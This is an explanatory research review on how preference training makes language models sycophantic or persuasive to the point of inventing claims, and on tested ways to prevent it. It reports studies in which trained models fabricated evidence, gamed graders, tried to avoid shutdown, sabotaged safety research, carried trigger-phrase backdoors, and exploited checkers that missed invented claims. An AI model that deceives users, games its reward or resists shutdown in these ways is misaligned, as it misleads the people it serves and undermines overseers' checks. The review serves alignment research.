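The GPT-4o episode leaves some doubt about what users want, because people in the A/B test liked the update, but within days it was clear that something was wrong. Controlled experiments provide more detail. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with an assistant. Some talked to an assistant that endorsed what they had done about as often as commercial models do, and the rest talked to one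 that did not.

People rated the sycophantic assistant's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves as 25% more in the right than the other group did, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. A second experiment found the same pattern among 804 people who read about hypothetical conflicts. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

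Participants rated quality as well as trust, so a developer can't avoid this bias just by asking users how good an answer was instead of how much they liked it.

People may also choose a sycophantic assistant after trying the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their chosen assistant had given the most useful advice.

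More sycophancy does not always win more approval. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, another was told to be strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed each version to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. In another, 200 people discussed contested topics, such as a four-day working week, with one version each.

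The table shows how often each version still had the right answer at the end of the factual test, and how much higher people rated it than the objective version on five-point scales:

| Version | Correct under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Baseline | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

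People liked the objective version least, but they did not like either sycophantic version significantly more than the baseline. Using these ratings as the reward would have favoured the baseline over the objective version, but given little reward for more sycophancy than that. This may be because earlier training had already made the baseline about as agreeable as users wanted. It agreed with users' stated views 72 to 80% of the time in tests where a neutral model would agree 50% of the time. But each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could have missed small differences.

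The results also don't show that people dislike accuracy, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of opinion, where there was often no right answer. Their instructions changed both the assistant's tone and how often it agreed, so people may have objected to how it disagreed with them. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. People with the objective version added the most words, but the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions.

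If tone explains the low ratings, a developer could make an assistant more accurate without making it less popular. The *RLHS* shoppers provide some support for this. They were almost as satisfied with the more truthful assistant as with the one that had learned to promise features that products lacked, even before they found out what they had bought.

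## Whether habits from persuasive writing spread to ordinary answers

A model that writes a shop's advertisements may also answer the owner's questions about tax, contracts and medicine. If training on persuasive writing makes the model more likely to invent facts in ordinary answers as well as in advertisements, it harms people who never asked for persuasion, and a developer cannot fix the problem by dealing with the advertisements alone.

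### The case that nothing spreads

Someone who asks a model to argue for a four-day week wants the best case for it and knows that the same model would argue the other side if asked, so the essay isn't testimony. Likewise, debaters argue whichever side they draw, and nobody concludes that they will lie about when the last train leaves.

Models can also keep genres apart. A model that has learned to write sonnets doesn't explain tax rules in rhyme, because the request indicates what kind of text to produce. Models could likewise limit the habits they learn from advertising to requests for advertisements.

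The formula for reward training supports this argument up to a point, because it reweights the possible answers to each request separately. Suppose a developer trains on a mixture of advertising requests and ordinary questions, and every answer to an ordinary question gets the same reward. The factor e^(βr) is then the same for all those answers and cancels out, so the optimum leaves their probabilities unchanged, however dishonest the advertisements become. But a real model uses the same parameters to produce both the advertisements and the answers, so training on advertisements can also change the answers, and experiments are needed to measure how much.

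### What developers' rules allow

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for its Claude models, applies the honesty rules to sincere assertions, which are statements the model makes in its own voice, so persuasive writing that a user has requested doesn't count as lying. Under the same rules, when Claude itself tries to influence someone, it should use legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, and appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant.

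The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, has five core values. OpenAI introduced this version in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the values is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. A model that carried its advertising habits into ordinary answers would break this rule.

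OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included manipulation in a short list of prohibited uses, or red lines. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the new version leaves those red lines unchanged. He also quotes a new passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where people most need its abilities.

Developers' rules describe how they want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average, but did worse on the rule against political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average. Both models are now old.

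### The reader did not ask

The argument from testimony depends on both sides knowing what kind of text it is. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Mowshowitz allows rare exceptions to a personal rule of honesty, such as playing devil's advocate or playing Diplomacy, a board game whose players have agreed that they may lie to each other. The shop owner who requests a lamp advertisement is in a similar position. Shoppers who read the advertisement expect it to be one-sided, but they haven't agreed to be given a made-up figure for how long the lamp lasts.

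Shoppers also have no place in OpenAI's chain of command, which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, so other rules have to protect shoppers. Under the Spec, the model should take care towards the people its work affects, and under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should not deceive third parties on behalf of the person it is working for. The permission to write persuasively therefore covers a one-sided but accurate lamp advertisement, not the invented 20 years.

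The distinction between one-sided and invented claims also matters for training. If a developer rewarded only advertisements that were one-sided but accurate, the model would be trained to do something its rules allow. Rewarding a draft with invented claims trains it to deceive when writing copy, and that habit may spread to other answers.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known evidence that a narrow habit can spread comes from training a model on computer code. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges in which a user asked for programming help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave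 none. The trained model also gave more false answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not produce it, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. Only the requests differed between the two sets of flawed code, so the damage seems to have come from what the replies implied about the assistant, which was helping users who requested flaws but betraying beginners by slipping flaws into their programs.

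This control supports the view that a clear request for persuasion keeps persuasive habits from spreading to ordinary answers, but the shop's case is closer to the beginner's program than to the security class. The shop supplied a product sheet and asked for an advertisement, not for a false product lifetime, and it got a defective advertisement without a warning.

Later work found the effect with other kinds of training data, some of them closer to advertising:

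- Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice on dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. As El and Zou note in their review of this research, a very small addition to a model's internal settings was enough.
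- Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained models on about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a grader, in tasks such as writing poems. GPT-4.1 went on to give unrelated harmful answers, including attempts to avoid being shut down. The trained models also preferred graders who knew less.

The preference for uninformed graders is particularly relevant to advertising, because a model that learns to write for shoppers who don't have a product sheet also learns to please graders who can't check its work.

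One explanation is that training strengthens a character the model could already play. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined the internal activity of OpenAI models and found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters in the models' training text. Training on bad advice made the pattern more active, and suppressing it made the answers less harmful. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour largely restored it. If training on advertising strengthens a hard-selling character who merely gushes, ordinary answers might only become more gushing. A character who makes things up would be more worrying, because the model might then invent facts in ordinary answers too.

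The penalty for drifting from the starting model gives some protection. El and Zou cite Kaczér and colleagues, who found that such a penalty reduced emergent misalignment but made the model worse at the task it was being trained for. A seller who wants the most persuasive advertisements therefore has a reason to keep the penalty low.

### How little bad data is enough?

Ordinary dishonesty is harder to spot than hostile answers about enslaving humans. Hu and colleagues (2025) measured it directly in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They trained open models on bad answers in narrow fields, such as insecure code and incorrect medical advice, and tested whether the models lied under pressure or deceived people in high-stakes situations. They compared what each model appeared to believe with what it said. The trained models became less honest in these tests too.

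Hu and colleagues next mixed bad answers into an otherwise normal training set. When bad answers made up only 1% of the data, honest behaviour fell by more than 20%. They also simulated an assistant that learned from conversations with its users, and its honesty declined when only 10% of the users were biased.

A developer who collects winning advertisements as training data could easily end up with more than 1% misleading examples by accident. GPT-4o judged 2.6% of the sales pitches that El and Zou's Llama model wrote after training to be misleading. If the next version of a model were trained on those pitches, the same share of its examples would be misleading.

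However, a pitch that calls a watch case silicone without evidence is much milder than dangerous medical advice, and may teach a model less about what kind of assistant to be. The 1% threshold may also depend on the test. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when roughly a quarter or more of the data was incorrect, although the internal pattern they identified became more active well below that level. Honesty under pressure may be easier to damage than general good conduct. The models and data also differed, so the two results don't provide a safe limit for advertising.

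### Labelling the behaviour as requested

If flawed code does less damage when the user requests it, a developer could add such requests to the training data. Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this. In the simplest experiment, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters, and added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When they removed the instruction afterwards, the model still answered in capitals, which the instruction had not mentioned, but mostly in English.

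The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues argue that an instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general during training. In the other paper, Wichers and colleagues explicitly asked for the bad behaviour, for example by requesting code that passed the visible tests but failed on other inputs. In four settings, the models learned less of that behaviour, without much loss of the skills the researchers wanted. Instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training were better at preventing models from learning it.

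Inoculation can also work in reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat and also became more willing to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious people. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%.

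How well an instruction keeps invented claims from spreading to ordinary answers depends on how strongly it calls for invention, and "Write an advertisement" doesn't ask for any. Let p be the chance that the untrained model invents a lifetime under a given instruction. When a model learns to imitate a text with an invented lifetime, the push towards inventing is proportional to 1 − p, so it is smaller when the instruction already makes invention likely.

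Now suppose that the model writes its own drafts in pairs, the developer keeps the winner of each pair, and an invented lifetime wins 60% of mixed pairs. The table uses made-up values of p for three instructions:

| Instruction during training | Drafts with an invented lifetime (p) | Push from one such text (1 − p) | Winners with an invented lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only the product sheet | 5% | 0.95 | 5.95% |
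| Write an advertisement | 20% | 0.80 | 23.2% |
| Make up the specifications | 95% | 0.05 | 95.95% |

Each invented text shifts the model almost as much under the plain instruction as under the strict one. The plain instruction also produces the largest gap between the drafts and the winners, 3.2 percentage points compared with 0.95 for the other two. An ordinary advertising request therefore gives little of the protection that inoculation depends on.

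Telling a model to be honest may teach it to ignore such instructions if training rewards dishonest drafts that win. El and Zou told their models to stay faithful to the source, and Wei and colleagues told their prosecutors to be honest, but both rewarded whatever won. Perhaps few drafts break the instruction at first, but training rewards each one that does and wins. If the habit of ignoring instructions to tell the truth spread to other tasks, it could be worse than a habit of writing bad copy.

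A developer could instead explicitly permit the model to invent claims during training and withdraw that permission before release. If inoculation works for advertisements as it did in these experiments, the released model should invent less, both in advertisements and elsewhere. It could still invent claims when a shop asked it to, and these would mislead shoppers as much as claims it invented unasked.

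A habit that appears only in some contexts can also be harder to detect. Betley and colleagues trained another model to write flawed code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the request. With the phrase, the model also gave misaligned answers to other questions, but without it the model seemed normal. Their original model also gave more misaligned answers when the required format resembled its training data. A model trained on advertisements might therefore pass a standard honesty test but still mislead people when they ask for something a bit like advertising, such as a product recommendation, a cover letter or a summary of a company's own research.

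### The missing test

A direct test would train a model on human preferences between persuasive texts and then measure its honesty on ordinary questions. Several experiments come close. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor models invented more facts when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, but both tasks gave the model someone to persuade. El and Zou looked for harms in the same three kinds of writing they had trained their models to produce. Liang and colleagues found smaller increases in misleading statements on benchmarks outside shopping, but they had trained an assistant on simulated approval. Meta trained AdLlama on real people's clicks but reported no measure of accuracy.

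Wei and colleagues found that training made the prosecutors worse at recognising invented claims, even when the researchers asked about them outside an argument. Of the results in this group, this is the closest to a test on ordinary questions. It suggests some damage beyond the persuasive writing itself, though the questions concerned the same kind of trial the model had trained on, and the reward came from a simulated juror instead of people.

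A better experiment would train two copies of one model, one on the advertisements that people preferred and the other on the same number picked at random from the same pairs. Both copies would then answer questions with known answers, questions that the supplied information doesn't answer, and questions about what they had just done. Comparing them would separate the effect of people's preferences from the effect of extra training on advertisements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false answers from 1% to 2%, the researchers would need about 2,300 questions for each copy.

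## Tested ways to keep persuasion honest

After models playing prosecutors learned to forge confessions, Wei and colleagues tried to prevent this by giving the models rules, showing them honest arguments, teaching them to recognise fabrications, and lowering their reward for manipulation. Only the lower reward still made a large difference by the end of training.

### Why instructions and clean examples wore off

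The rules forbade the 11 misaligned strategies, such as inventing evidence and telling the juror what to believe. To get clean examples, Wei and colleagues set aside 200 training cases, had a model argue them, and kept 614 conversations in which an automatic judge found no forbidden strategy. The prosecutors then learned to imitate these conversations. The table shows how much each preparation reduced the number of forbidden strategies per trial before reinforcement learning began:

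| Preparation | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean examples | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Rules and clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini | −45.1% | −16.4% |

Wei and colleagues then trained the prosecutors for 100 steps on the juror's belief alone, and the forbidden strategies quickly came back. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer of them than ordinary models at the same stage.

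The formula for reward training suggests why. Rules and examples change how often a model invents facts before reward training, but not how well those inventions score. Suppose clean examples cut the lamp model's rate of invented lifetimes from 20% to 5%, while shoppers still choose the invented draft 60% of the time. Reward training would then raise the rate to 29% at β = 5 and 75% at β = 10.

One prosecutor in an assault case wrote in its reasoning that it would avoid all forbidden strategies, including false claims. It then told the juror that a letter dated from 1 November 1849, "just one week before the assault". The evidence gave no date for any such letter, and the assault took place on 3 November.

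The model may have failed to distinguish invented evidence from real evidence, so Wei and colleagues also trained prosecutors to do this while they learned to persuade. Invented claims averaged fewer than 10 words and real items more than 32, so a model could have passed by judging length. To prevent this, they added paraphrases of real items and real items with one detail changed. The prosecutors became almost perfect at recognising inventions, but a forged confession earned the same reward whether or not they could recognise it as forged, and they used about as many forbidden strategies as before.

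### Lowering the reward for manipulation

The method that worked best subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward = rise in the juror's belief + a small formatting bonus − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

The prosecutors received the rules as well, and training lasted 200 steps. The table shows the changes in forbidden strategies and in the prosecutors' effect on the juror's belief:

| Starting point | Model | Forbidden strategies | Effect on belief |
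|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 4 billion | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Rules only | 8 billion | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini | 4 billion | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Clean examples by GPT-5.4-mini | 8 billion | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Without the penalty, training had raised the smaller model's effect on belief by about 76% and the larger model's by about 132%. The penalty therefore removed more than half of the prosecutors' gain, though part of that gain had come from forged evidence. The results were similar with a different model as the juror, and when the prosecutor models were then given the tasks of selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

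Pressure tactics, such as telling the juror which verdict to reach, fell more than distortion of the facts did. This may be because a model can stop writing "I urge you to update your belief" without checking anything, but has to compare its claims with the evidence to avoid distortion.

How the penalty is counted may also matter. Each strategy is penalized 0.3 once per trial, so a prosecutor who invents ten witnesses loses no more than one who invents a single witness. An invention also still increases the prosecutor's total reward if it raises the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. For example, a forged confession that took the juror from 45% to 95% would earn 0.5 and lose 0.3, for a net gain of 0.2. A developer could instead penalize every invented claim, or give no reward to an argument that contains one.

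The penalty also depends on the judge, and people checked the judge's verdicts on penalised prosecutors only from halfway through training. A prosecutor that trains longer has more chances to find manipulation that the judge misses.

The rules allowed some misleading arguments. The judge's instructions did not count an unjustified conclusion as a false claim if it started from real evidence, and they also allowed framing and statements about what was missing, such as "there is no alibi".

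Wei and colleagues print part of a penalised prosecutor's argument in the case of the sailor's stolen bag, where an earlier prosecutor had forged a confession. The penalised prosecutor used neither a forged confession nor surveillance video, but it still raised the juror's belief from 10% to 82% in two rounds. In those rounds it never mentioned that Mrs Ackerman, the wife of one defendant, had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself. Jurors expect a prosecutor to leave out evidence that helps the defence, and this juror had been warned of it in the instructions, but a shopper who asks an assistant for advice gets no such warning.

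### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Wei and colleagues chose the figure of 0.3, but theory can also supply one. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a trait more common. Subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every text with the trait multiplies m₁, the average of e^(βr) among those texts, by e^(−βλ). The trait's rate stays the same if the result equals m₀, the average among the other texts, which gives

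λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

If the answer is negative, training is already making the trait rarer and the penalty is zero.

In the lamp example, m₁ is 1.5^β and m₀ is 1, so λ is ln 1.5, or 0.405, whatever the pressure. This equals the lead that invented drafts had over the others. Without that lead, invented drafts make up 20% of the model's output after training, the same share as before.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the result of ordinary training as little as possible. The penalty is the same for every draft with an invented lifetime and doesn't change the order of the accurate drafts, so the model can still learn which of those shoppers like best. But the penalty only stops the problem from getting worse, and one advertisement in five would still contain an invented lifetime. At β = 5, a larger penalty of one full point would reduce the rate to about 1.3%.

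The right penalty can also depend on how hard the developer trains. In the earlier example where one accurate draft in a hundred has a brilliant line, the smallest penalty is 0.23 at β = 1 and zero at β = 2.

All of this requires something that can detect the trait. Suppose a checker overlooks one in five invented lifetimes, perhaps because the wording is unusual, and shoppers like those drafts as much as the other invented ones. The table gives the share of all drafts with an invented lifetime after training:

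| Method | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| Penalty of 0.405, perfect checker | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Penalty of 0.405, checker misses one in five | 22% | 37% | 76% |
| Rejection of every draft caught, checker misses one in five | 7% | 28% | 74% |

Under strong optimization pressure, even rejecting every text the checker flags hardly helps, because training favors the made-up claims that the checker misses. Improving the checker would help more than raising the penalty.

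Shapira and colleagues warn about this problem too. They suggest using a language model, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity as the detector, but expect any of them to make systematic mistakes that training could exploit. They study agreement with a user's mistake, which is especially hard to detect because a reply can implicitly endorse a view. An invented product lifetime is easier to detect if the checker has the product sheet.

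They also describe their correction as theoretical, since they did not train a model with it. They cite experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Those experiments support the general idea of a penalty, but don't show that the smallest penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than a cruder one.

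### Rating the advice after the purchase

A developer can delay asking users for feedback without changing the question. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues do this with a method they call hindsight simulation. After a simulated customer decides what to buy, a language model simulates the consequences, for example by revealing whether the television they chose has the resolution they wanted. The customer rates the conversation only after learning this.

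When the customer rates the assistant after seeing a simulated outcome, the rating depends partly on something the assistant's promises cannot change. This works only if the model that simulates the outcome does not base it on what the assistant said. Even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to exaggerate, because exaggeration does not improve the simulated product.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b with simulated customers. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and actual benefit is the same score for purchases as in the shopping experiments described earlier:

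| When the customer gave feedback | Satisfaction | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a 70-billion-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers did better even when the small model simulated the outcomes. But satisfaction fell by more than half, which could deter a company that judges its assistant by ratings.

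Real people were easier to please. Human shoppers gave the assistant trained with hindsight an average of 3.71 out of 5, even after buyers had learned whether their product met the requirement. These shoppers' actual benefit was 0.43, compared with −0.16 for those whose assistant was trained on immediate approval. Only 23% of buyers in the hindsight group regretted their purchase.

Some of the improvement carried over to other tasks. HaluEval tests, among other things, whether a model can recognise invented answers to questions. Llama-3-8b was right 57% of the time on this test before either kind of training, 50% after training on immediate approval in the shop, and 58% after training with hindsight.

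Hindsight ratings protect customers only from problems they later discover. In the experiment with people, buyers learned whether the product had the one feature they needed, and people who bought nothing learned nothing more. An assistant could steer a customer to an expensive vacuum cleaner with the right filter without mentioning a cheaper one that also had it, and the customer would still be satisfied. An assistant that wrongly told someone that nothing in the shop was suitable would also avoid a bad hindsight rating.

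The simulation must also run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, in their model, feedback gets closer to the ideal as the customer sees further ahead. A simulation of the lamp's first year would show a working lamp and a happy owner, whatever the advertisement had promised about the next nineteen years. In the shop, the researchers also had a table of the products' real features, but the lamp's product sheet doesn't list a lifetime that a simulator could use.

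### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Instead of waiting for a bad purchase, a developer can measure what the listener has come to believe. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* introduces a measure of this kind, called belief misalignment:

belief misalignment = (listener's distance from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of messages from the speaker

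Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer goes from thinking there is a 50% chance of one to thinking there is a 90% chance. The buyer's distance from the truth has grown from 0.5 to 0.9. Abdulhai and colleagues use a language model to estimate the listener's beliefs, then add up the distances for all the listed features.

Belief misalignment can detect misleading hints that a count of false statements would miss. When 20 people rated 60 conversations for deception, their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment and 0.61 with the share of messages that contained a falsehood.

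Abdulhai and colleagues then used the measure as a reward. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to persuade a buyer to view a house over several turns of conversation. The table compares it with other approaches, using scales rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Approach | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, no further training | 0.53 | 0.49 |
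| Llama 3 70B Instruct, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 27B, told to be truthful | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B, imitating filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning to lower misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning reduced belief misalignment by 77.6% compared with the Instruct model. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant sacrifice in performance, but task success fell by about a quarter. The drop is less surprising because this run rewarded the model for lower misalignment, not for persuading the buyer. Imitating filtered conversations reduced deception less but left task success almost unchanged, so it may suit a seller better.

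A conversation can score low and still be dishonest. If the seller lies about the garage and tells the truth about the basement, one belief can move as far from the truth as the other moves towards it, and the total comes to zero. Dropping the lie would lower the score further, so training discourages it, but someone who looked only at the average might miss the lie. Adding harmless messages also makes a positive score smaller, because the formula divides by the number of messages.

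The larger gap is that the measure covers only the listed features. A seller can describe the garage and basement accurately while giving the buyer a false idea of the neighbours or the risk of flooding. The measure also requires someone to know the truth about each feature. If nobody knows how long the lamp lasts, the formula cannot determine whether the shopper is wrong to believe it lasts 20 years.

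### Checking drafts before people compare them

Even with a penalty for lying, a very persuasive lie can still gain more reward than the penalty takes away. A developer can avoid this by checking each draft against the product sheet and letting judges compare only the drafts that pass. The judges can then choose the most appealing draft without having to weigh appeal against accuracy.

Wei and colleagues removed conversations with forbidden strategies from the examples the prosecutors imitated, but the effect wore off when reinforcement learning began without the filter. This is some indirect evidence that a developer would have to keep checking new drafts throughout training.

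The check needs careful design. Wei and colleagues found that a language model was unreliable when they just asked it to detect fabricated evidence. So they had it list the evidence the argument used, then separately list any new person, object, document, date or number. Anything else that went beyond the evidence went into a third list, which they did not penalize as false information.

A check like this would catch "Light your desk for 20 years" because the number is not on the product sheet. It would probably pass "A lamp to grow old with", which gives shoppers much the same idea without a figure. Training against the check could therefore replace invented facts with puffery. That would be an improvement, since shoppers are less likely to rely on a vague phrase, but the advertisement would be no more informative.

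People could do the checking instead, though this would cost more. Asking raters to look for errors first would help, as it did in Hosking and colleagues' experiments. But raters also need enough time to check the source. In Wen and colleagues' study, hurried evaluators had access to the passage but still accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers about it.

Paltering is the hardest problem for any such check. A product sheet contains nothing that contradicts "Not one customer has ever returned this lamp", even if the lamp went on sale this morning. The raters in *Machine Bullshit* also hardly agreed on which replies were paltering.

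Liang and colleagues then showed 300 other people the automatic judge's verdicts and reasoning, and these people agreed with its verdicts on paltering 92% of the time. The reasoning may have helped them notice something they would otherwise have missed. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may also simply have persuaded people to agree.

Ratings given in hindsight would expose some paltering that a fact-check misses. If the $268 vacuum cleaner had no suitable filter, the customer who bought it because it "may meet your requirement" would find out and could lower the rating. For the lamp, a developer could ask shoppers how long they think other customers have owned one. If they answer "years", the advertisement has misled them, even though every sentence in it is true. Someone would have to think of that question before training began.
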